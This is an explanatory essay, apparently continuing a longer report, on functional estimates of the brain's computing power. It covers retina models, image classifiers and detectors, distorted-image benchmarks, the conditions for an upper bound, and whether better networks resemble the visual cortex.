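Batty et al. (2017), in *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, used recurrent networks, which carry information over from one time step to the next. One of these captured about 80% of the variation in firing that a model could hope to explain. Carlsmith worked out its running compute from its design. It takes in a patch of 31 by 31 pixels and has two layers of 50 units, each of which also receives its own layer's previous outputs:

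$$(31^2 + 50) \times 50 + (50 + 50) \times 50 \approx 56{,}000\ \text{multiply-adds per step}$$

Each step lasts 0.83 milliseconds, so the network needs about 1.3e8 FLOP/s if we count multiplications and additions separately. Carlsmith rounds this to 1e8. He assumes each ganglion cell needs its own network, so a million cells need 1e14 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's other example is a three-layer convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every point of the image. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained it on salamander retinal cells. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses, where the retina's reliability sets a limit of about 0.8. The network needs about 2e10 FLOP to predict one cell's firing for one second. Predicting more cells adds very little computation, because only the last layer grows. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor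 Stephen Baccus* (2020), Baccus, a neurobiologist who worked on the network, could imagine it covering 2,500 cells. That would take 2.2e10 FLOP/s in total, or about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, the whole retina would take about 1e13 FLOP/s.

To get from the retina to the brain, Carlsmith compares their sizes in several ways:

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 1e9 | From the convolutional network's 1e13 | From the recurrent network's 1e14 |
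|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3–1e4 | 1e12–1e13 | 1e16–1e17 | 1e17–1e18 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3–1e5 | 4e12–1e14 | 4e16–1e18 | 4e17–1e19 |
| Synapses | 1e5–1e6 | 1e14–1e15 | 1e18–1e19 | 1e19–1e20 |

Moravec's figure gives 1e12 to 1e15 for the whole brain, and the two networks together give 1e16 to 1e20. The choice of basis alone changes the result by up to a thousandfold. Estimates of the retina's volume also differ. Moravec's ratio of 100,000 implies 0.015 cubic centimetres, while another estimate that Carlsmith cites is 0.4 cubic centimetres.

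### How much of the rise comes from the task

Moravec allots each ganglion cell 100 operations ten times per second, while the recurrent network uses about 110,000 operations per cell 1,200 times per second. The shorter time steps therefore account for a factor of about 120 of the difference, and the extra operations per step account for a factor of about 1,100.

The new task requires some increase in time resolution, because a program that processes the scene ten times per second can't predict precisely timed spikes. It is much less clear that the task requires the extra arithmetic. Carlsmith suspects that these networks use more compute than the retina's job requires, possibly much more, because their designers chose the input size and layout without showing that a smaller network would fail. He is also struck by the size of the gap. If Moravec was right about edges and motion, as a computer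 scientist Carlsmith consulted expected, the functions Moravec left out would have to take 10,000 to 100,000 times as much compute as the ones he included.

Image classifiers give another reason for doubt. EfficientNet-B2, run ten times per second, uses about as much compute as the convolutional retina model, but it takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, compared with the retina model's 2,500. It also classifies the object in the image, which presumably requires detecting edges.

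The estimate from the convolutional network also depends heavily on how many cells are assumed to share its compute. A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells. If Carlsmith had divided the compute by ten cells instead of 2,500, he would have got 2e9 FLOP/s per cell and 2e15 for the retina, about 200 times his figure, for the same network. He had no firm basis for choosing the number of cells. Dividing the compute among many cells seems right, since Meister describes the retina as following roughly the same rules at every point. By the same argument, Carlsmith's figure for the recurrent network is probably too high, because it counts work separately for each cell that neighbouring cells could share.

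Meister's standard model offers a way to estimate what the fuller task needs. In its simplest form, the signal *G* of a ganglion cell is

$$G = \sum_i w_i\, N(B_i)$$

Each *B* is the signal of a bipolar cell, a neuron between the light receptors and the ganglion cells. The signal is a weighted sum of the light that has recently fallen on a small area. The function *N* passes on strong signals and blocks weak or negative ones, and the weights *w* set how much each bipolar cell contributes. Some versions add inhibition from another class of cells. With different weights and filters, the same small circuit explains sensitivity to texture, approaching objects and motion in one direction. Many of the functions missing from Moravec's list may therefore require different weights and filters more than they require extra computing power.

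In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister says that a model of the whole retina would need at most one simple unit per cell, and probably fewer. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the retina has about a billion synapses. If such a model performs one operation per synapse every 1 to 10 milliseconds, it needs 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP/s for the synapses, plus at most a similar amount for the cells.

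| Approach | Operations per ganglion cell per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s for the retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and motion detection (Moravec) | 100 | 10 | 1e9 |
| A simple unit for every cell | about 1,000 | 100–1,000 | 1e11–1e12 |
| Recurrent network (Batty et al.) | about 110,000 | 1,200 | 1e14 |

By this estimate, the more faithful task requires 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as Moravec's figure. The neural networks use 10 to 1,000 times more than that, and the excess may be waste. This argument is only rough, because nobody has run the simple circuit in the middle row on a whole retina. Carlsmith also reports that neural networks predict responses to natural scenes better than some simpler models do, so the simple circuit may leave out some of what the retina does.

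There are also reasons to expect a higher figure. The networks were given only small black-and-white images from a narrow range of scenes. According to *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2016), a network needs a richer set of internal features to predict responses to natural scenes than to random flicker. The models also leave out the retina's adjustment to light and dark, though Meister thinks adding it would take little extra compute. He says that three variables capture most of the adjustment and that ordinary forward processing would still take most of the compute.

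### From labelling to detection

Similar problems arise in the visual cortex. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020), the vision scientist Kate Storrs says that naming the main object in a picture is a tiny portion of what the visual system does. People see a space they could walk through, full of objects with positions, materials and uses, and she guesses that the brain recognises objects only by building on such a description. But she says some of this richness is an illusion. For instance, we don't see sharply or in colour at the edges of our vision, so an estimate shouldn't include the computation needed for a perfect picture of the whole scene.

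Object detection includes some of what the benchmark leaves out, because a detector has to find every object of the kinds it was trained to recognize and mark where each one is. Carlsmith's example is EfficientDet-D7, which some of EfficientNet's developers designed to be efficient. It uses 3.25e11 operations per image, over 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2.

Multiplying the whole-brain estimate by 300 would be a mistake, because EfficientDet-D7 was close to the best detector of its time, and part of its compute went towards a high score rather than the change of task. Carlsmith also points out that it isn't clear what human-level detection would mean.

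The brain share should also increase, because a network that locates several objects does more of the visual cortex's work than one that names a single object. If it does ten times as much, the whole-brain figure rises by a factor of 30 instead of 300. Carlsmith doesn't make this adjustment, and there is no good way to measure its size, but leaving the share unchanged assumes that locating several objects takes no more of the brain than naming one.

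Finer input also requires more computation. Carlsmith adjusts for this with a factor of 10, based on the number of fibres in the optic nerve. Counting the retina's roughly 100 million light receptors instead would give a factor of over 600, but the retina condenses their signals before they reach the cortex, and that work belongs in an estimate for the retina. Detectors often take larger images than classifiers do, so they need a smaller correction.

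Some extensions of the task add little computation. ImageNet's contest has 1,000 categories, while one generous estimate is that people can recognize 30,000. In EfficientNet-B2, only the last layer depends on the number of categories. It connects about 1,400 features to 1,000 outputs, which takes 1.4 million multiply-adds out of a billion. Increasing the outputs to 30,000 would add about 4% to the total, not counting any computation for the better features the network might need to tell so many categories apart.

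### Unusual and distorted images

A network can also match people on ImageNet and do much worse on other pictures of the same objects. When Barbu and colleagues (2019) tested recognition systems on ObjectNet, which shows objects in odd positions, performance dropped by 40% to 45% compared with other benchmarks. Further training on ObjectNet images helped only a little. Carlsmith based his correction factor on BiT-L because of this drop.

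Geirhos and colleagues (2018) compared people and networks more directly by showing each image to people for only 200 milliseconds. The networks were over 5% more accurate on ordinary images, while people generally did better on altered ones. A later review by Geirhos and colleagues (2020) attributes such failures to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on features that happen to accompany the right answer in its training images. Storrs doesn't find this surprising, since training a network only to name objects doesn't reward it for learning more than naming requires.

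By 2023 the gap had narrowed, at a high running cost. Google's ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion adjustable numbers, was much more likely than earlier networks to classify an object by its shape when its surface texture suggested something else, as people nearly always do. A vision transformer applies almost all its adjustable numbers once to each patch of the image, so

$$\text{multiply-adds per image} \approx \text{adjustable numbers} \times \text{patches}$$

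With an image 224 pixels wide and high, cut into 256 patches, ViT-22B needs about 5.6e12 multiply-adds, or 5,600 times as many as EfficientNet-B2.

Much smaller networks now do well on distorted images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that older tests had become too easy because networks trained on images from across the web have already seen blur and noise. So they invented six distortions that rarely appear online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with geometric shapes. Nineteen people looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 broad categories. They averaged 47.0%, and the best person scored 55.2%. The best network, EVA-G, scored 67.5%, and ResNet-50 scored 19.9%.

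Li and colleagues' results table gives each network's accuracy but not how much compute it takes to run. The formula above gives a rough estimate, because the networks' names include the patch and image sizes and their parameter counts are well known (about 86 million for ViT-B and 300 million for ViT-L and EVA02-L). For each of four standards, the next table lists the network in their results that meets it with the least compute. The last column uses Carlsmith's middle-case brain share and no further correction factor.

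| Standard to meet | Network | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person's overall score | ViT-B | 17 | 2e14–2e15 |
| Best person's overall score | ViT-L | 78 | 8e14–8e15 |
| Average person's score on every distortion | EVA02-L | 310 | 3e15–3e16 |
| Best person's score on every distortion | none | – | – |

For this test, the correction factor for EfficientNet-B2's 1 billion multiply-adds would be between 17 and 310. Carlsmith's factor of 100 falls inside that range.

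The standard matters so much because people and networks do badly on different distortions. ViT-L beats the best person overall, but mostly because it scores 98.6% on images with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, where the best person scored 63.4%. It does worse than that person on four of the six distortions. No network in the table matches the best person on mosaics.

Several features of the test affect what the compute figures mean. Sixteen categories are easier to tell apart than 1,000. On the other hand, people had 2.5 seconds per image, while the formula assumes ten images per second, the same mismatch as in the original ImageNet estimate. The networks weren't designed to minimize computation either, and a smaller one might do as well. They are also no longer new. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024 that scored 54.1% and 50.2%,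 and OpenAI and Google have since released far stronger models.

Better accuracy on distorted images doesn't always require more compute to run the network. EfficientNet-B3 scored 33.2% and ResNet-50 scored 19.9%, though the standard version of EfficientNet-B3 uses less than half as much arithmetic. Li and colleagues also trained a large vision transformer on images with the same six distortions, and its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88% without any change in its size. A network's failure on unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that it is too small, although the trained network can't be compared fairly with people, who hadn't practised on those distortions.

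Adversarial images are pictures altered slightly to fool a network. Carlsmith expects the compute needed to match people on them to be much harder to estimate than the compute needed for larger images or more categories. He also treats how vulnerable people are to similar tricks as an open question, so an estimator has no settled human score to compare the network with.

### Whether the mistakes have to match

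A network may reach the human score by a different route. To test for this, researchers measure error consistency, which is how often two observers are right and wrong on the same images, compared with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. κ was at most about 0.45 between people and the networks that Li and colleagues tested.

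*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an older collection of answers that people and neural networks gave to distorted images. The networks were usually more accurate than people on clear or barely altered images, but people often did better under heavy blur. At almost every level of difficulty, people's mistakes resembled other people's more than any network's. Networks trained on both images and text came closest overall.

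Carlsmith doesn't require a network to make the same mistakes as people, since a functional estimate concerns how well it does the task. That is reasonable as long as the network does the task. Li and colleagues suspect that some networks use what is left of the background when stickers cover nearly all of the object. A network that guesses "boat" from a strip of water is marked correct, but it hasn't recognised a boat, and it would fail if the boat were in a car park. If a network's mistakes differ from people's, that is a good reason to test it on more kinds of images before accepting that its compute is enough for the task.

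Xu and colleagues measure each distortion by how far it lowers human accuracy, and they leave out conditions in which people do no better than guessing. Anyone estimating the brain's computing power should do the same when choosing images, because the compute a model needs to recognise things that people can't see is not evidence of what the brain does. LAION-C's harshest settings include some images that people can't recognise.

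### Reporting the two changes separately

An estimate may change because methods have improved, because the task has changed, or both. To separate these, the estimator needs the compute for the old task with new methods:

$$\frac{\text{new task, new methods}}{\text{old task, old methods}} = \frac{\text{old task, new methods}}{\text{old task, old methods}} \times \frac{\text{new task, new methods}}{\text{old task, new methods}}$$

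The first factor on the right is algorithmic progress, and the second is the cost of the fuller task.

For example, Inception-v4 labelled images at the human level in 2016 with 13 billion multiply-adds, while EfficientDet-D7, which detects objects, uses 325 billion. This 25-fold increase combines two changes. The compute for labelling fell 13-fold by 2019, with EfficientNet-B2, and the move from labelling to detection then raised it 325-fold. Detection also became more efficient, since EfficientDet-D7 used 13 times fewer operations than the previous best detector and scored higher.

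Both networks in the second factor should come from about the same year, or the estimate of the compute the task needs will include some of the effect of algorithmic progress. If the new task covers more of what the brain region does, the estimator should also state the new brain share. The estimator must also remove any part of the correction factor that allowed for the same ability. For example, an estimate based on ViT-L's score on distorted images shouldn't also include Carlsmith's factor of 100 for coping with unfamiliar photographs.

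For the retina, we can report only the second kind of change. The estimate rose from 1e9 to between 1e13 and 1e14 when researchers replaced edge and motion detection with spike prediction, and the higher estimate includes an unknown amount of unnecessary computation. To measure progress on the new task, someone would have to fix a set of recordings and a level of accuracy, such as 80% of the explainable variation, and look for the network that reaches it with the fewest operations per cell.

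## Deciding what the figure bounds

A functional estimate falls when engineers find more efficient software and rises when the estimator chooses a task that covers more of what the brain does, even though the brain itself hasn't changed. Before using the figure, we have to decide whether it describes the least compute that any possible program would need for the task, the least that any known program needs, or the computing capacity of the brain itself.

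The least computation that any known program needs for a fixed task can only fall or stay the same over time, because old programs still work after someone writes a better one. For matching the human score on ImageNet without extra training images, this minimum was 13 billion multiply-adds per image in 2016 and 1.0 billion from 2019 to 2024.

The least that any possible program would need is fixed, and nobody knows what it is. A working network proves that its own compute is enough for its task, so the true minimum can't be higher than that:

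$$F_{\text{minimum}} \le F_{\text{known}}(2019) \le F_{\text{known}}(2016)$$

The task also needs a memory limit. A program with a giant table of every possible image and its label could look up each answer with almost no arithmetic. Carlsmith excludes such cases by assuming memory is adequate but not unrealistically abundant.

The brain's capacity is also constant, but it isn't part of this chain of inequalities. We can know that a billion multiply-adds are enough to label a photograph without knowing how many the brain could do, or how many it uses for that task.

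Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge with only one other bridge to learn from. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough, though a cleverer design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, we can still ask how many bricks would do the same job. But the question of how many bricks the steel bridge "is equivalent to" has no clear answer until we say what we want to know.

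### What the brain's own capacity could mean

In an appendix, Carlsmith goes through what people might mean by the brain's FLOP/s. They might mean the least compute with which any program could do the brain's tasks. They might count only programs that work in a brain-like way, or only those that people or an evolution-like search could actually find. Or they might be comparing the brain to a computer in some other way, such as by the number of operations it performs per second.

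One of his tests is to apply these definitions to a computer whose capacity we already know. A good definition should give about 1e14 FLOP/s for a V100 graphics processor, but many don't. The chip has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and get 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high.

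If we require the program to be brain-like, we still have to choose how brain-like. Carlsmith's example is an old microprocessor, the MOS 6502, running the game Donkey Kong. To play the game "the way the 6502 does it", a program might have to copy every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the processor's overall layout. Each choice gives a different FLOP count, and nothing about the chip makes one choice right.

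He finds one definition more promising. Given a perfect programmer who can make the device do any useful task it is capable of, the device's capacity is the compute an ordinary computer would need to match the most demanding of those tasks. This definition gives the right answer for a V100, since no programmer can get more than 1e14 FLOP/s out of it. For a brain, we would have to decide what counts as programming. Teaching a person through speech and books surely counts, and rebuilding their neurons into a different device does not, but it is hard to draw the line between them.

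On this definition, the brain's capacity is at least as large as the true minimum compute needed for any task the brain can do. A known program for such a task may use more compute than the whole brain could supply if it is inefficient, or far less, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. If so, no program could do those tasks with much less compute than the brain's capacity, so a whole-brain figure well below that capacity would be too low. Carlsmith didn't investigate the claim, and even if it is true, recognising objects may not be one of those tasks.

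### The conditions for an upper bound

Carlsmith's aim is to find an amount of compute that is enough for any task the brain can do, taking the tasks one at a time. A functional estimate is an upper bound on the least compute needed for this if:

- the machine does everything that the assumed share of the brain does, and does it as well;
- the assumed share is no larger than the true share;
- the rest of the brain's work needs no more compute, per unit of brain, than the machine uses for its part.

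Suppose a machine that runs on 1e12 FLOP/s does all the work of a thousandth of the brain. If none of the other 999 pieces of that size needs more than 1e12 FLOP/s, then 1e15 FLOP/s is enough for the whole brain. It may be far more than enough, especially for a task that uses only some of the pieces.

To see what happens when a condition fails, let *M* be the FLOP/s of the network at human speed, and *k* the multiple of this needed to do all the work of its part of the brain. Let *s* be the true share, and *r* the compute that the rest of the brain needs per unit, relative to that part. Then the compute that is enough for the whole brain is

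$$kM\left(1 + r\,\frac{1-s}{s}\right) \approx \frac{k\,M\,r}{s}$$

The approximation holds when the share is very small. A functional estimate assumes *r* is 1 and uses guesses for the correction factor *k* and for *s*. In Carlsmith's middle case, *M* is 1e10, *k* is 100 and *s* is 0.1%, the larger end of his range, which gives 1e15 FLOP/s. The next table keeps that estimate fixed and varies the true values.

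| What is actually true | *k* | *s* | *r* | Enough for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every guess is right | 100 | 0.1% | 1 | 1e15 |
| The network's part needs more compute | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1e16 |
| The share is smaller | 100 | 0.01% | 1 | 1e16 |
| The rest of the brain needs more per unit | 100 | 0.1% | 5 | 5e15 |
| All three | 1,000 | 0.01% | 5 | 5e17 |
| The rest needs more, but the share is larger | 100 | 1% | 5 | 5e14 |

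These failures don't require extreme assumptions. BiT-L, the network behind the factor of 100, uses about 800 times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2 if it runs on large images, and 0.01% is the low end of Carlsmith's range. The value of 5 for *r* is only an illustration. If all three guesses are wrong in the same direction, the estimate is 500 times too low, and the true figure is above the synapse-based range of 1e13 to 1e17.

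In the last row, the rest of the brain doesn't meet its condition, but the bound still holds because a cautious guess about the share compensates. An estimator can therefore make the bound more likely to hold by choosing a small share and a large correction factor, though this also makes the bound less informative.

### Whether the machine does its part's work

Image classifiers don't do everything the visual cortex does. In *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, Kar and DiCarlo (2023) review research on what they call core object recognition. This is the ability to identify objects in the central 10 degrees of the visual field from a glimpse of less than 200 milliseconds. They chose these limits partly because people recognise shapes best at the centre of their gaze and the eyes typically rest on one point for about 200 milliseconds.

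People learn more from a glimpse of an object than its category. In Kar and DiCarlo's example, someone who briefly sees a photograph of an owl can probably also say which side of the picture the bird was on, whether it was in front of a branch, whether they had seen such a bird before, and whether the picture was threatening. An object's position, size and material all count as part of core recognition, but an ImageNet score doesn't measure them. Kar and DiCarlo are still optimistic that models of core recognition will explain much of how people see these other properties. If they are right, the computation needed to see them may overlap a great deal with what a classifier already does.

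The visual cortex also processes things that aren't in the current image, which a simple image classifier doesn't do. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which people saw a grating appear to rotate between two positions. The researchers could reconstruct the intermediate angle from activity in V1, although that angle never appeared on the screen.

Neurons in the visual cortex also keep learning, while an artificial network's connections stay fixed once training ends. The factor of 3 in the training formula suggests that a network that learned from everything it saw would use about three times as much compute as one that didn't. Several neuroscientists whom Carlsmith consulted favoured estimates of this kind for the brain. Others thought learning could take far more compute, for example if the brain adjusts individual ion channels (the pores that let charged particles into and out of a neuron)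 as well as synapses.

A correction factor of 100 easily covers a factor of three, unless the estimator has already assigned the full 100 to something else. Carlsmith's middle case assigns all of it to generalising to unfamiliar photographs.

### Whether the rest of the brain needs more

The evidence for the condition on the rest of the brain is better than it may seem, at least when the estimator measures the share by counting neurons. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons, or 80%, are in the cerebellum, which is best known for controlling movement. The cerebellum makes up about 10% of the brain's volume and uses less than 10% of its energy, so its neurons use, on average, at most about a thirty-sixth as much energy each as neurons elsewhere. If energy use is even a rough guide to the compute needed, most of the brain's neurons need much less compute than those in the visual cortex.

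Neurons in the rest of the cortex, by contrast, might do more than those in V1, because each has more tissue to itself. In one comparison that Carlsmith cites, V1 has 1.2 to 3.5 times as many neurons in a given volume as the other areas. But the whole cortex has only about 16 billion neurons. Even if every neuron outside the cerebellum needed 3.5 times as much compute as one in V1, and every neuron in the cerebellum needed a thirty-sixth of that amount, the average per neuron across the brain would be about 0.8 times the figure for V1, so the condition would still hold.

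This calculation assumes that the volume and energy use of brain tissue indicate how much arithmetic it does, which may not be true. It also works only if the share is measured in neurons, because the small neurons of the cerebellum provide no margin when the share is measured by volume or energy.

A few people born without a cerebellum, which contains 80% of the brain's neurons, have only mild problems. Carlsmith doesn't reduce the estimate on that basis, because it has to cover every task the brain can do, and some of them, perhaps neurosurgery or calligraphy, probably depend on the cerebellum.

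### Why a lower estimate is a riskier bound

The condition on the rest of the brain becomes harder to meet whenever vision software improves. The estimate assumes that software could do the rest of the brain's work as efficiently, neuron for neuron, as the latest network recognises objects. But a better vision algorithm doesn't reduce the minimum computation that this work requires.

For example, suppose that everything outside V1 needs at least 1e14 FLOP/s. If we compare an image classifier with the whole of V1 and use no correction factor, the whole-brain estimate is 2e14 FLOP/s with a network from 2015 and 3e12 FLOP/s with EfficientNet-B2, from 2019. The 2015 estimate would be a valid upper bound, while the 2019 estimate would be about 30 times too low. Each network is equally good evidence that its own compute is enough for its own task, but basing a whole-brain estimate on the newer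 one means assuming more about programs that nobody has written.

The older estimate is higher, so it is a valid bound whenever the newer one is, and it may still be valid if the newer one isn't. An estimator who wants a figure that is very likely to be enough therefore has reason to keep the older estimate, or to support the newer one with efficient programs for other brain functions.

There is a reasonable case for accepting some of the reduction. Many of the methods that improved image recognition, such as residual connections and distillation, aren't specific to vision and may reduce the compute needed for other tasks by a similar factor. Others rely on properties of images. For instance, applying the same small filter at every point works because an edge looks much the same wherever it is. These savings may not carry over to planning or memory.

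### When the share may have no meaning

All of this assumes that there is a true share for the estimator to overstate. Carlsmith asks what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, which raises the possibility that there isn't one. A wheelbarrow and a horse's legs both carry loads, but the wheelbarrow does it by rolling, which no part of a leg does. We can compare how much each can carry without learning what percentage of the legs the wheelbarrow replaces.

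A milder version of the problem occurs when tasks share neurons. Suppose that a brain region has 100 groups of neurons. Recognising objects uses 80 of them, guiding the hand uses 80, and 60 take part in both. Measured by activity, object recognition takes up 80% of the region. But the region could lose only 20% of its groups if it no longer had to recognise objects. Carlsmith mentions both ways of defining a task's share, and considers the second hard to apply because it requires guessing how evolution would have rebuilt the region.

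In this example, the right definition is the one that gives 80%, because a network that recognises objects has to do the work of all 80 groups, including the 60 that also help to guide the hand. The region therefore needs 100/80 of the network's compute. Using 20% instead would make the figure four times higher, which would still be safe as an upper bound but looser than necessary.

That reasoning fails if the network, like the wheelbarrow, gets its answers without doing anything that corresponds to the work of those groups. Then the claim that the share is at least 1% isn't false, but there is nothing to check it against. We still know that the network's compute is enough for labelling photographs. To show that some amount is enough for more than that, we would have to build machines that do more and add up the compute they use.

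### Efficient programs as a gauge of neural work

Moravec and Drexler are more confident about the comparison. They think the compute an efficient program uses is a fair gauge of how much useful computation the neurons it replaces are doing. Evolution strongly favoured good vision, so the visual system probably doesn't waste much of its capacity. If programmers also avoid waste, their program should need a similar amount of compute to do the same job.

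This argument also supports scaling up from the retina to the rest of the brain. Moravec suggested that because vision matters so much, the retina may do more computation for its size than the average piece of brain. The same compute per unit would then be more than enough elsewhere. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is highly optimised and fairly uniform, which could make it a biased sample. But Meister told Open Philanthropy that the retina is not particularly simple compared with other neural circuits.

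Drexler's version doesn't depend on the retina. He starts from a machine that performs 1e15 FLOP/s and asks what fraction of it a program would need to match people at some task. He then compares this with the fraction of the brain's activity that could be contributing to the same task:

$$\text{machine's capacity relative to the brain} = \frac{\text{fraction of the brain's activity}}{\text{fraction of the machine}}$$

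The speech recogniser in his estimate needs a millionth of the 1e15 FLOP/s machine but corresponds to more than 0.1% of the brain, so the machine has at least 1,000 times the brain's capacity. The same calculation gives a ratio of 100 for the translation system, and he makes a similar comparison with Google's Inception networks for image recognition. All his ratios fall between 10 and 1,000, which puts the brain at 1e12 to 1e14 FLOP/s. He concludes that the machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw computing capacity.

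Measuring the share by activity avoids having to assign each brain region a single job. But the comparison still requires the program to do everything that this activity does. A person who listens to a sentence also understands it, notices the speaker's mood and thinks of a reply, while a speech recogniser only writes it down. With the speech figures, Drexler's conclusion has a wide margin for errors of this kind, which would have to add up to a factor of more than 1,000 before 1e15 FLOP/s was too little. The margin is much smaller with a ratio of 10.

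The weak point of the gauge view is its assumption that evolution and programming economize on the same thing. The brain evolved under pressure to save energy and space. It had to be built from slow, unreliable neurons using the instructions in a small genome, and each change had to modify an existing design. A brain could be close to the best possible under those constraints and still do a great deal of work that a computer can leave out.

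For example, several neurons may carry the same signal so that the brain can average out noise, which a computer has no need to do. Carlsmith cites a study that found that the joint activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons could be described with about ten variables. If a program can track ten numbers where the brain uses a thousand neurons, the program's compute may well be enough to do the neurons' job. But it is a poor measure of the brain's capacity, because needing less compute isn't a sign that the neurons are idle or badly organised.

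### What the falling figures and a plateau can show

The falling estimates are a problem for the strict form of the gauge view. The least compute known to be enough to match the human score on ImageNet fell 13-fold between 2016 and 2019, so the 2016 and 2019 networks can't both be accurate gauges of the tissue they replace. Someone in 2016 could have correctly said that the best engineers in the field had worked hard on their program, and still have overestimated the compute needed by a factor of 13.

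Supporters could reply that only the most efficient possible program gives an accurate estimate. But nobody knows how close current programs are to that, so each new estimate is only an upper limit on the eventual one. Supporters could also say that the method was never meant to be accurate to better than a factor of about 100. That is a fair defence of Drexler, because better programs only make it easier to argue, as he does, that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough. It doesn't help anyone who wants to use a functional estimate to say how much computing the brain does.

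If the view were right, the known minimum should eventually stop falling, once programmers became as good as evolution at saving compute. The minimum for matching the human score on ImageNet did fall much more slowly after 2019. But this may instead be because designers lost interest in reducing operation counts, or because one family of methods reached its limit while another would do better.

Even a plateau at the true minimum would only be the least compute needed to label ImageNet photographs. The brain may use much more than that for the same task, and it also does other things with the same neurons. To estimate the brain's capacity from the plateau, we would still need to assume that the brain is nearly as efficient as the best possible program.

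Several plateaus would be better evidence than one. If the compute needed for recognising objects, transcribing speech and predicting the retina's signals all levelled off at about the same number of FLOP/s per neuron, the match would be hard to put down to chance. There is no sign of such agreement yet. Drexler's figures for speech and translation lead to whole-brain estimates that differ by a factor of ten, but the shares are too uncertain to tell whether the two figures agree.

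### Whether better networks are more like the visual cortex

Another way to test the gauge view is to look inside the networks. Carlsmith cites a hypothesis by the neuroscientists Yamins and DiCarlo that a layered network can efficiently learn only a few ways to recognise objects, and that brains and artificial networks both arrive at them. If so, artificial networks should become more like the visual cortex as engineers improve them.

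The standard way to measure this is Brain-Score, an online collection of tests based on recordings from monkeys. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes the main tests, in which a network processes the same images that the monkeys saw. A simple statistical fit, made using 90% of the images, predicts each neuron's response from the activity in one layer of the network. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses to the other 10%. The tests cover V1, the intermediate areas V2 and V4, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which handles the last stages of object recognition. A separate test compares the mistakes that the network and the animals make. A score of 1 is the best that any model could achieve, given the noise in the recordings.

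At first, more accurate networks predicted neural responses better. An early study with Brain-Score found a correlation of 0.92 between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its ability to predict IT responses, though the relationship was already weaker among the best networks.

The trend then reversed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys had seen each picture in many positions, which revealed which parts of it their neurons responded to. The most accurate networks fit the recordings less well than some less accurate ones. Their best-fitting units responded strongly to the background, while the monkeys' neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces.

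One of their comparisons bears directly on Carlsmith's correction factor. ConvNeXt tiny, a small network with 74.3% top-1 accuracy, predicted the neurons' activity as well as the larger ResNetv2-152x4, which has 84.9% accuracy and the same layout and width as BiT-L. The extra compute that Carlsmith assumes a network needs to handle unfamiliar photographs therefore doesn't seem to make it more like this part of the brain. The evidence is limited, since each monkey saw only 14 different pictures and all the recordings came from areas that respond especially to faces.

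*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), a later analysis of hundreds of networks, reaches the same conclusion. On Brain-Score's IT recordings, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the neurons' responses better up to about 70% accuracy, where they explained about half of the variation. Above that, more accurate networks did worse. EfficientNet-B2, at 80.1%, is well past that point. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beat people on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a 2019 network for phones. The larger versions of EVA-02 use hundreds of billions of multiply-adds per image, while phone networks typically use a billion or less.

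Linsley, Feng and Serre also looked for features that could explain why some networks match the neurons better than others. ImageNet accuracy and the amount of training data both mattered among the less accurate networks, but no feature they tested, including the number of layers and adjustable connections, mattered among the more accurate ones.

Those two studies used networks that other people had trained in many different ways, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size, data and training. Gokce and Schrimpf avoided this problem by training over 600 networks themselves, including ResNets, EfficientNets and vision transformers of various sizes. They found that resemblance to the brain levelled off instead of declining. With *C* as the training compute in units of 1e13 FLOP, their fitted curves are

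$$\text{neural score} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad\qquad \text{behavioural score} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

Increasing the training compute from 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP raises the neural score from 0.35 to 0.42, and its curve levels off at 0.48. The same increase raises the behavioural score from 0.19 to 0.39, and that curve has no limit below 1. Larger networks with more training keep getting better at matching the monkeys' pattern of mistakes but improve much less at matching the responses of their neurons. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the range of networks they trained.

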